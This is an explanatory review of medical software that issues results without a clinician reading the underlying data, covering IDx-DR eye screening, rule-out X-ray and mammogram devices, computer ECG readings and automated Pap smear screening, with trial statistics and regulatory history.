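# Clinical AI that reports results without a clinician reading them

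## What it means for a result to go out unread

Some medical software issues a diagnosis, or reports an image as normal, without a clinician looking at the image. Clinics in the United States can use such software to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. In Europe, companies hold certificates for software that reports normal chest X-rays and normal mammograms (breast X-rays) in place of a radiologist.

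The American eye test is the simplest case. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Suppose a man with diabetes visits his family doctor. A member of staff photographs his retinas and uploads the pictures to a cloud server, where a program called IDx-DR analyses them. Within minutes, the doctor receives a result saying either that the man has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the screen is negative and he should repeat it in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR in 2018. Muoio reported in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that it was the first AI diagnostic system on the US market that could give a screening decision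 without a clinician's interpretation.

An autonomous result is one that reaches the patient or the treating clinician without any clinician having read the underlying image, recording or case. A closed case is one that the software reports as normal or negative and that no person reads afterwards. Closed cases are riskier than positive results because nobody has a reason to look again at a patient whose disease was missed until next year's screening or the first symptom. After a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient and corrects the mistake.

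### Four ways to divide the reading

According to Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, most FDA-authorised imaging AI is used to help with diagnosis or to prioritise images for a radiologist to read. In either case, the radiologist reads every image and may catch what the software missed.

Software can also draft the report for a person to sign. Aidoc (2026), a radiology software company, says its program First Read generates preliminary report text from a chest X-ray while the clinician keeps final approval. The signed report records that someone read the image, but that person may not have read it closely. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten report-drafting models, raised the risk of automation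 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A hurried signature may add little, but it still means that a clinician had access to the image and took responsibility for the reading, so the result does not count as autonomous.

Some software removes the images it scores as free of disease from the radiologist's queue, so that no human reads them, and leaves the rest for the radiologist. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, call such software a rule-out device. The European chest X-ray and mammogram systems are rule-out devices because their certificates cover only normal reports. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, so a case closes unread only if the software replaces both of them.

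IDx-DR goes further and answers every case, positive or negative, apart from ungradable images, which are too poor for it to give a result.

Evidence for one of these arrangements does not carry over to another. A study showing that radiologists read better with software does not show how well the software performs without them. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Eleven compared software alone with human readers, six compared readers with and without its help, and four did both. Software improved readers' performance fairly consistently, especially among the less experienced. Software alone did well on fractures and some chest findings, but worse on subtle findings and poor images. Eighteen of the studies were retrospective, and none measured patient outcomes. The reviewers conclude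 that the evidence supports only supervised use. That seems right for radiology as a whole, but a review of so many different tools and tasks cannot establish whether any single narrow device needs supervision.

### What the American Medical Association means by autonomous

In American medical billing, "autonomous" has an official definition that does not quite mean "unread". The American Medical Association (AMA), a national body of doctors, maintains the CPT codes that identify medical services to insurers. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three categories by its output and the role of that output in care. The AMA's coding panel first accepted the scheme in 2021 and revised it in May 2026; the new wording takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

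Under the revised wording, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification or drawing a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software derives something new from its input, such as a risk score or an index, that contributes to the patient's management, but it does not interpret the result independently. Autonomous software derives such parameters and interprets them without a physician taking part at the time. Its output should establish a diagnosis or recommend a specific course of management, and the software may also start one.

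The autonomous category has three levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of management, and a physician must use judgment to carry out the recommendation or reject it.
- At Level II the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it happens, for instance by sending an alert.
- At Level III the software starts management by itself and continues unless a physician chooses to intervene. Physicians oversee its performance, typically over many interventions.

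These levels rank how much a physician has to do after the output arrives, not whether anyone looked at the image. The eye test seems to fit Level I, the lowest, because a doctor still has to make the referral, but no clinician has read the photographs. It is also unclear what the doctor could base a judgment on. A family doctor who does not read retinal photographs can know the patient's history and distrust a surprising result, but has no independent view of the retina to check it against.

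The revision also loosened a requirement in the AMA's 2021 *CPT Appendix S*, which required a physician's interpretation and report for both assistive and augmentative software. The new text states this requirement only for assistive software. Physicians had asked for clearer guidance on when software output could stand independently, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The number of codes classified under the scheme has grown from one in 2021 to 43.

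### Counting the errors among closed cases

To measure how often a closed case is wrong, a study needs a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the verdict of expert graders, which it treats as the truth when scoring both machine and human. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In the 900-patient study behind the FDA's decision, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, according to Muoio. For 1,000 hypothetical patients, 200 of whom have the disease, those rates give the following counts, rounded to whole people.

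| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 175 | 84 | 259 |
| Negative result (closed case) | 25 | 716 | 741 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (175 of 200) and specificity (716 of 800) come from the columns. The patient and the doctor know only the result, so they need the predictive values, which come from the rows. Of the 259 positive results, 175 are correct, a positive predictive value of 68%. Of the 741 negative results, 716 are correct, a negative predictive value of 96.6%. The other 25 people, 3.4% of the closed cases, go home with a disease the test missed.

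The rows change with prevalence, the share of those tested who have the disease. Here is the same test in a group where 1% have it.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Closed cases | 741 | 887 |
| Closed cases with missed disease | 25 | 1 |
| Error rate among closed cases | 3.4% (1 in 29) | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| Negative predictive value | 96.6% | 99.9% |
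| Positive predictive value | 68% | 8% |

The error rate among closed cases falls about 24-fold even though the software has not improved. This follows from Fan and colleagues' formula for negative predictive value, Q/(ρ + Q), where π is prevalence, Q = (1 − π)/π, and ρ = (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. For this test ρ is about 0.14, so a negative result cuts the odds of disease to roughly a seventh. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1 to 28, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 700.

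So a high negative predictive value is weak evidence of a good test when the disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, a program that reported every case as negative without analysing any images would be right 99% of the time. Low prevalence also doesn't reduce the chance that the test misses someone who has the disease, which is about one in eight in both groups.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next, but they may not. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review of deep-learning studies in radiology in which performance fell by 6% on average, and by as much as 44%, when researchers tested the software on data from elsewhere.

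### Choosing how many cases to close

A program's sensitivity and specificity also depend on its operating point. The software gives each image a score, and the operating point is the threshold at which it calls a case positive or negative. A developer who wants to miss very little sets the threshold so that the program closes only high-confidence normals, images that score far below the level for abnormality. The program then closes fewer cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that tuned the threshold this way and reached sensitivities above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. At those specificities, a radiologist would still have to read between 33 and 72 of every 100 normal X-rays.

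Even with measured results, it can be hard to say whether such a trade-off is worthwhile. Fan and colleagues examined a retrospective American study of 26,540 mammograms, of which 0.7% showed cancer. The original readings, by one radiologist each, had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.5%. The researchers then simulated a rule-out device that removed 19.3% of the cases from the radiologists' queue. Sensitivity fell to 90.1% and specificity rose to 94.2%. The simulation could hardly have moved either figure in the other direction, because removing cases from a radiologist's queue can change the results only by eliminating false alarms or losing cancers the radiologist had detected.

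From those rounded percentages, the device would spare about 200 women a false alarm for each cancer it missed that would otherwise have been detected. Fan and colleagues weighed the two errors using an earlier estimate that a correct answer for a woman with cancer is worth 162 times as much as a correct answer for a woman without it. That estimate assumes that experienced American radiologists already strike the best balance between the two errors. With this weighting, the device comes out very slightly ahead, but the margin is well within the statistical uncertainty. The measure counts only right and wrong answers, so it leaves out the radiologists' time, which is the main reason for wanting such a device.

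Closed mammograms are also difficult to check. Women who are not recalled after screening seldom have follow-up examinations, so finding out how many of them had cancer is costly.

The damage also depends on which cancers the software misses. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for several standard statistical models, that a rule-out device works better when the software and the radiologist score diseased cases alike and healthy cases differently. If the software rules out only cancers that the radiologist would also have missed, its errors do patients no extra harm. If it rules out healthy women who look suspicious to the radiologist, it prevents false alarms. So two programs that are equally accurate on their own could do different amounts of harm in the same clinic.

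### Where regulators allow it

The chest X-ray and mammogram systems that may report without a reader hold European certificates. Nash and colleagues note that Oxipit's ChestLink received the first CE Class IIb mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. Class IIb is the second-highest risk class in EU device law, and an outside body must certify any device in it. Countries need not permit the practice even when a device is certified. Nash and colleagues write that radiation rules in the United Kingdom still require a human to sign each report. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short item on a trade news site, reports that Vara obtained a CE certificate for mammograms in September 2026.

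The FDA appears to have authorised no radiology system to report without a reader. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the agency to hold off, arguing that safe autonomous software was a long way away, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. In April 2026 Mastrianni and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA when they wrote the 2023 paper on rule-out devices, still described such devices as a future technology. Palmer reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised even software that drafts reports for a radiologist to sign. Some of this software has since gained breakthrough designation, most recently in the company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), which brings closer contact with the agency and faster review but not permission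 to sell. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that radiology is the largest specialty on the FDA's device list. These sources do not replace an entry-by-entry search of that list, so an overlooked exception remains possible.

The table compares these radiology systems with the eye test, which entered the American market through De Novo, the FDA's pathway for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. Later devices can cite a De Novo device as their predecessor. Developers have also built software to read electrocardiograms, Pap smears, tuberculosis X-rays and images of suspected skin cancer, and how much humans check its results varies widely.

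| System | What it reads | Cases it closes | Where it has authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Retinal photographs of adults with diabetes | Those negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy | United States (FDA De Novo, 2018) |
| ChestLink | Chest X-rays | Those with no abnormality | European Union (CE Class IIb) |
| Vara | Screening mammograms | Normal examinations | 32 European countries (CE certificate, September 2026), according to Blake |

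## Electrocardiograms and Pap smears: the earliest machine readings

Machines were reading medical tests decades before IDx-DR. Most electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis above the tracing. A physician should then check it, a step called an overread. Laboratories also examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, for early signs of cancer. In 1998 the FDA allowed laboratories to file up to a quarter of their Pap smear slides without anyone looking at them.

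### How an electrocardiograph produces a diagnosis

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) takes about ten seconds. Ten electrodes on the chest and limbs produce twelve leads, each of which shows the heart's voltage from a different angle. The machine turns these signals into a diagnosis in five steps:

1. It converts the voltages into numbers, several hundred per second, and filters out interference from muscles and mains electricity.
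2. It finds each heartbeat by its tallest spike, the QRS complex, which appears when the main pumping chambers contract. It then averages similar beats to get one clean example.
3. It marks where each wave starts and ends, including the small P wave from the upper chambers, and measures the heights, widths and gaps.
4. It feeds these measurements into a set of rules or a trained model.
5. It prints the matching statements, such as "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "normal ECG".

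In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting. A rule for detecting it might be based on irregular gaps between beats and the absence of consistent P waves. But interference from a patient's trembling can hide the P waves, and a few early beats can make a normal rhythm look irregular. The machine may then print "atrial fibrillation" for someone who doesn't have it.

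Programmers based many early rules in ECG programs on what cardiologists told them. Kors's thesis on improving these programs (1992) included a computer language to help cardiologists refine the classification. Other programs learn from tracings with known diagnoses.

Physicians were already reading ECGs when the first programs arrived, so hospitals treated the computer's reading as a draft. The printout typically carries the word "unconfirmed" until a physician signs it.

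Early tests gave hospitals little reason to stop requiring a clinician's signature on computer readings. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreu-Lima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases. Clinical evidence, rather than the cardiologists' opinions, established the correct diagnoses. The median program classified 69.7% of cases correctly, against 76.3% for the median cardiologist. The best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists, but a hospital that bought a machine did not necessarily get one of them.

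Those figures come from early studies. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, a comparison of newer products, notes that such studies tested programs that are no longer available, some of which used an electrode arrangement that hospitals have since abandoned.

### When the overread comes too late or changes nothing

In an American emergency department, a technician or nurse usually records the ECG and shows it to an emergency physician. If the patient might be having a heart attack, the physician should look at it within ten minutes of the patient's arrival. The physician starts treatment based on that first look, and a cardiologist may not sign the official reading until hours later or the next day. In a family practice, the doctor who ordered the ECG may be the only person who checks it.

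The computer's reading often needs correcting. *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, 2005) found that 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements on 4,297 ECGs needed revision, or 7.8% when patients with pacemakers were excluded. Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist at NewYork-Presbyterian, warned in a hospital statement that doctors sometimes rely too much on the computer, and that it can both miss atrial fibrillation and report it when it is absent.

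Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, studied what happened when physicians did not correct a computer's mistaken ECG reading. They reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, the physician who ordered the ECG had not corrected the mistake.

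Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Ninety patients had unnecessary tests. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation because of the wrong reading.

Physicians caught the computer's error in about three patients out of four, but the overread failed in the rest, even though every one of these ECGs was supposed to get one. The study began with ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so it could not measure how often the computer missed the condition.

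A missed abnormality is harder to discover. *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post on the emergency medicine teaching site Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes an ECG that the computer labeled "sinus rhythm" although the patient had atrial flutter, an abnormal rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers beat very fast. The writer noticed the error while going through stored ECGs.

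The printed diagnosis also influences the person checking it, an example of automation bias. *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports a randomised experiment in which residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs with and without the computer's reading. A correct reading raised the share of findings they identified correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. When the computer was wrong, residents made the same error 67.7% of the time if they saw its reading and 34.6% of the time if they did not. Their accuracy was also lower when they saw a wrong reading, at 48.3% compared with 56.7% without it, although a difference of that size could have been chance.

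*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that a single correct suggestion improved ECG readers' accuracy and a single incorrect one substantially reduced it. Readers' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right, so asking physicians to recheck a reading only when they feel unsure would miss many errors.

It is less clear how often these mistakes hurt patients. The review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) found that computers and physicians both made frequent errors, but the errors seldom led to bad outcomes. A physician also has the patient's symptoms, blood tests and earlier ECGs, any of which can expose a wrong reading.

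### Whether a "normal" ECG can go unread

Emergency departments record many ECGs at triage, when staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Each one interrupts a physician who is treating another patient. If the computer's "normal" readings were reliable enough, physicians could read those ECGs later.

*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) tested computer readings of 855 triage ECGs. The computer labelled 222 of them normal, and cardiologists disagreed with 13 of those readings. Two emergency physicians reviewed the 13, and one of them would have changed one patient's care, by providing a bed immediately.

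The researchers reported a negative predictive value of 99%, counting as an error only the one ECG that would have changed triage. If all 13 disagreements count as errors, the figure is 94%. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for the 99% figure extended down to 97%, so the results are compatible with as many as 3 important errors in every 100 normal readings.

Litell, Meyers and Smith (2019) rejected the proposal in *Emergency physicians should be shown all triage ECGs*. A blocked coronary artery may change the ECG only slightly at first, but more heart muscle dies the longer the artery stays blocked. A high negative predictive value does not show that the computer rarely misses heart attacks, because most people who have an ECG at triage are not having one. To settle the matter, researchers would have to collect ECGs from many patients with heart attacks and count how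 many the computer labelled normal.

The case for reporting ECGs without a clinician reading them is stronger when the patient has no symptoms. The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research, in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, considered whether a computer could replace a skilled reader for such patients. It concluded that the best programs might be as accurate as people at recognising normal ECGs, but warned users about missed disease and false alarms.

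### DeepRhythmAI and recordings that last for weeks

Some abnormal rhythms come and go, so a patient may wear a recorder for days or weeks. Physicians seldom read these recordings from start to finish. Usually a technician uses software to review the recording and selects episodes for the physician's report.

In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, the monitoring company iRhythm analysed the recordings with its algorithm, and its technicians reviewed the possible findings. The research team received the reports and did not do its own overread.

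*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could analyse heart recordings without a technician. The software, DeepRhythmAI, uses neural networks to find and classify every heartbeat, then works out the rhythm. The researchers ran it on old recordings from 14,606 American patients, who had worn a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. During the patients' original care, 167 certified technicians had analysed the same recordings using an older algorithm.

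To decide whether the software or the technicians were right, 17 panels of three expert readers examined 5,235 short ECG strips without knowing either's conclusions. The main results covered five critical arrhythmias (dangerous or clinically important rhythm disturbances). The table gives sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of reported episodes that were real).

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, technicians | Positive predictive value, software | Positive predictive value, technicians |
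|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the main chambers), 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the main chambers), 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat), 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
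| Third-degree block (no signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers) | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

Overall, the software missed 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. An arrhythmia counted as missed if the reader found no episode of it anywhere in the recording. The technicians were about 8 times as likely as the software to miss one when monitoring lasted one or two days, and about 18 times as likely when it lasted eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that fatigue and the volume of data may explain some of this gap.

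However, the software raised more false alarms than the technicians did, about one for every 6 recordings compared with one for every 14. Nearly three-quarters of its reports of ventricular tachycardia were wrong. A false warning of a dangerous rhythm may cause some worry and extra work before a physician dismisses it.

The advantage over technicians is large enough to take seriously, but the software probably misses more arrhythmias than the study reports. The panels checked only strips on which the software or the technicians had reported an arrhythmia, plus some ordinary and unreadable ones. The study did not count arrhythmias that both missed. The software had also marked the position of each heartbeat on the strips, which may have influenced the panels, although they could correct the marks. Medicalgorithmics, which makes both DeepRhythmAI and the recorder, is listed among the authors'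 affiliations. The study's steering group met without the company's employees.

No patient in the study received care based on the software's results. Under Johnson and colleagues' proposal, a physician would still receive the report and confirm the episodes the software had selected, but no health professional would see most of the recording. If the software found nothing important, the physician would have no episodes to confirm and no technician's review to rely on, so the negative report would be an autonomous result even if the physician signed it.

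*Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks* tested a more cautious arrangement, in which cardiologists used AI software to analyse 1,000 recordings, each 24 hours long. Their results were no worse than those of specialists using a conventional system in routine practice.

### AutoPap and the slides that nobody reads

A laboratory worker reads a Pap smear by searching a glass slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. The work is slow and repetitive, and a few abnormal cells are easy to overlook among thousands of normal ones. American laboratories had to rescreen 10% of slides, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

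The first machines helped recheck Pap smear slides that a person had already called negative. As of December 1997, the FDA had approved two devices, PAPNET and AutoPap 300 QC, for this use only, according to the CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

NeoPath wanted its AutoPap machine to read Pap smear slides before people did and to remove some slides from human review altogether. An FDA advisory panel rejected the application in September 1996. NeoPath then added data from about 31,500 slides and claimed that its system was statistically superior to current practice, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported.

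The supporting trial covered more than 25,000 patient slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms. The trial compared ordinary practice with AutoPap as laboratories would use it, with people still reading most of the slides, so the better overall result does not by itself show that it was safe to leave the other slides unread.

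AutoPap scanned each slide and ranked it by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. The FDA's approval of May 1998, which Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, came with several limits:

- The machine could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
- It had to select at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review.
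- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high risk.
- Trained staff had to operate it under a qualified supervisor.

Without the machine, staff at a laboratory with 10,000 slides would read them all and rescreen 1,000, for a total of 11,000 readings. With it, they could leave 2,500 slides unread, read the other 7,500 and read 1,500 a second time, for a total of 9,000. If these second readings replaced the ordinary 10% rescreen, the laboratory would save at most 18% of its readings, and more of the remaining work would go to suspicious slides.

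### How often the unread slides contained disease

The best test came years later in England, after AutoPap had become FocalPoint. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) was a randomised trial with samples from more than 72,000 women in Greater Manchester. Staff read 48,271 slides twice, once in the ordinary way and once with help from either FocalPoint or a rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System. The worse result determined the woman's care, so no woman in the trial depended on the machine alone.

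FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. Those slides contained 3.1% of the cases of CIN2 or worse, the precancerous changes that doctors treat to prevent cervical cancer. A random 22% of slides would have contained about 22% of the cases. Among routine screening samples, the share of cases in the slides marked for no review was below 1%.

Out of 10,000 slides, FocalPoint would leave 2,200 unread. If 1.5% of the women have CIN2 or worse, as in the twice-read group as a whole, about five of those unread slides, or roughly 1 in 500, would come from women with the disease. The true number could be higher, because some women probably had disease that neither reading found.

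Across the two systems, machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading for CIN2 or worse. In most of the missed cases, the machine had directed the reader to the abnormal cells, but the reader had failed to recognise them. Kitchener and colleagues therefore advised against introducing machine-assisted reading, but thought leaving the lowest-risk slides unread deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time.

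Earlier studies, which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, also found few serious abnormalities among the slides the machine would have left unread. In one, staff quickly reviewed 24,503 of them and found 31 suspicious enough to need follow-up. The researchers estimated a negative predictive value of 99.99%, but only about half of the women who needed a repeat smear had one. In another study, of 8,688 slides, the unread group included 5.8% of the slides with low-grade changes but none of those with high-grade changes.

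Because the FDA openly allowed laboratories to leave some slides unread, researchers had a defined group to check. They could count the slides, look for missed disease and compare the harm with the time saved. The rules also limited the group's size and excluded high-risk slides. ECG overreads are much harder to judge this way. A physician's signature looks the same whether they studied the tracing or glanced at the printed diagnosis, so hospital records do not show how many ECGs effectively go unread.

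AutoPap's arrangement would not be safer for every test. A physician who glances at an ECG can still notice something wrong, as physicians did for most of the patients in Bogun's study, but nobody can do so with a slide the laboratory has filed unread. A missed abnormality is less dangerous in cervical screening than in emergency care because precancerous changes usually develop slowly and women return for repeat tests, whereas a blocked artery needs treatment within hours.

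### What became of FocalPoint

In 2001, the FDA extended its permission to SurePath, a newer method of preparing slides from cells suspended in liquid. But *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, a 2024 paper on a newer system, describes the rival ThinPrep Imaging System as the first widely adopted machine-learning device for primary screening. That system selects 22 areas of every slide for a person to examine, so no slide goes unread.

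Cost may have limited FocalPoint's appeal. Kitchener and colleagues cite an Italian estimate that the system would cost about the same as manual reading only in a laboratory that processed 60,000 samples a year and left 30% of them unread. They also saw a strong case for screening first with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, instead of a smear. Laboratories that make this change have fewer slides to read.

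FocalPoint's maker, BD, was still advertising it in April 2026, with the option of leaving up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unread. It is unclear how many laboratories use it.

Newer systems still have a human reader. Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA reviewed through the De Novo pathway, displays images for laboratory staff and pathologists to examine. Techcyte (2026), a pathology software company, announced in August that a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, had replaced FocalPoint with Techcyte's AI system, SureView. The software selects images and marks suspicious cells, and the laboratory's cytologists assess and sign out the cases.

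## Diabetic eye screening without an eye specialist

IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, has no limit on the share of cases it can report without a clinician reading them, whereas AutoPap could leave at most a quarter of a laboratory's slides unread.

### One examination from camera to result

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe both the software and the trial behind the FDA's decision. The camera operators in that trial were ordinary clinic staff who had never photographed an eye. After four hours of training, they followed these steps:

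1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye with a desktop camera. One centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. A computer sends the four pictures to a server, where a first program checks that they show the right part of the retina and that the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.
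3. The operator can try three times. If the pictures still fail, the patient receives drops that widen the pupils, waits up to 30 minutes, and sits for up to three more attempts.
4. Once the pictures pass, a second program searches them for signs of diabetic damage. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels).
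5. A further algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient.

Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples. IDx, the software's developer, trained and tested them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that detecting specific signs of the disease, such as haemorrhages, lowers the risk of racial bias because these signs indicate disease in patients of any race. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but it included only 198 patients with the disease and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

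A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another test in a year. If the pictures never pass the quality check, the result is "insufficient quality", and the clinic should repeat the test immediately or refer the patient. The software sends its result straight to the patient's electronic record, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes.

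### Who may have the test

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a republished copy of the agency's summary, adds that the device is labelled for stable patients with no visual symptoms. The company supplied no data on children, and the trial's youngest participants were 22.

The trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters (drifting spots in the field of view). It also excluded anyone with known macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) and anyone who had had retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections into the eye. The trial's accuracy figures therefore do not apply to these people, who need an eye specialist whatever the software reports. The labelling warns that the test does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease.

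### The trial of 900 people

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people. After IDx-DR had produced its result, a professional photographer used a different camera to take four stereoscopic pairs of wide-field photographs of each eye for the reference standard. Together, these covered more than twice the area that IDx-DR analysed. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to measure retinal thickness and can reveal swelling that a photograph does not show.

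Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs on the severity scale of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). They did not know the software's results, and the majority decided each grade. More than mild disease meant an ETDRS level of 35 or higher, or macular oedema, in at least one eye.

Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre could not supply a complete grading for 40 of them, and the software classed the images of another 33 as inadequate, which left 819 people.

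IDx and the FDA had agreed on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues report 87.2% and 90.7%, both above target. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, since it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below its target. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, was entirely above its target.

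An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study, where the experts who set the reference standard saw only the same photographs as the software. In the trial, the readers had better images that showed more of the retina, and showed it in three dimensions, so they could find disease that IDx-DR's photographs did not show.

### Why there are two sets of figures

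The FDA's figures come directly from the counts. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it (89.5%).

The paper's main figures come from a statistical model. Too few participants had retinopathy, so partway through the trial the researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar. These recruits made up 101 of the 198 people with the disease and 218 of the 621 without it. The model estimated that the specificity would have been 90.7% without this extra recruitment. This implies the software wrongly flagged about 13% of the disease-free people recruited for high blood sugar, compared with 9% of the others.

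The difference in sensitivity comes instead from the Firth adjustment, which the researchers used to reduce small-sample bias. For a single proportion, it amounts to adding half a person to those detected and half to those missed, which gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%. The FDA's summary also describes sensitivity as corrected for the extra recruitment, but according to the paper, the researchers did not make that correction.

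The modelled specificity is the better guide to how the system would perform in an ordinary clinic, but the counts are better for working out what happened to the people in the trial.

### The 25 people with wrong negative results

| Result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative (closed case) | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total with a result | 198 | 621 | 819 |
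| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |

Of the 581 negative results, 25 were wrong. That is 4.3%, or about 1 in 23.

Most of these 25 people had relatively early disease. The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. One of the 25 people it missed was among the 29 whose photographs showed significant macular oedema. The other 24 it missed must therefore have had level 35, the lowest grade that counts as more than mild.

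The results look slightly worse once the OCT scans are included. The software missed four of the 51 people who then counted as having sight-threatening disease.

The FDA considered the risk from missed cases low, partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and patients would be tested again. But another photograph of the same eye is unlikely to correct a mistake. When operators repeated the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people, 23 got the same result every time. Next year's test would probably catch a missed case only if the disease had become more visible by then.

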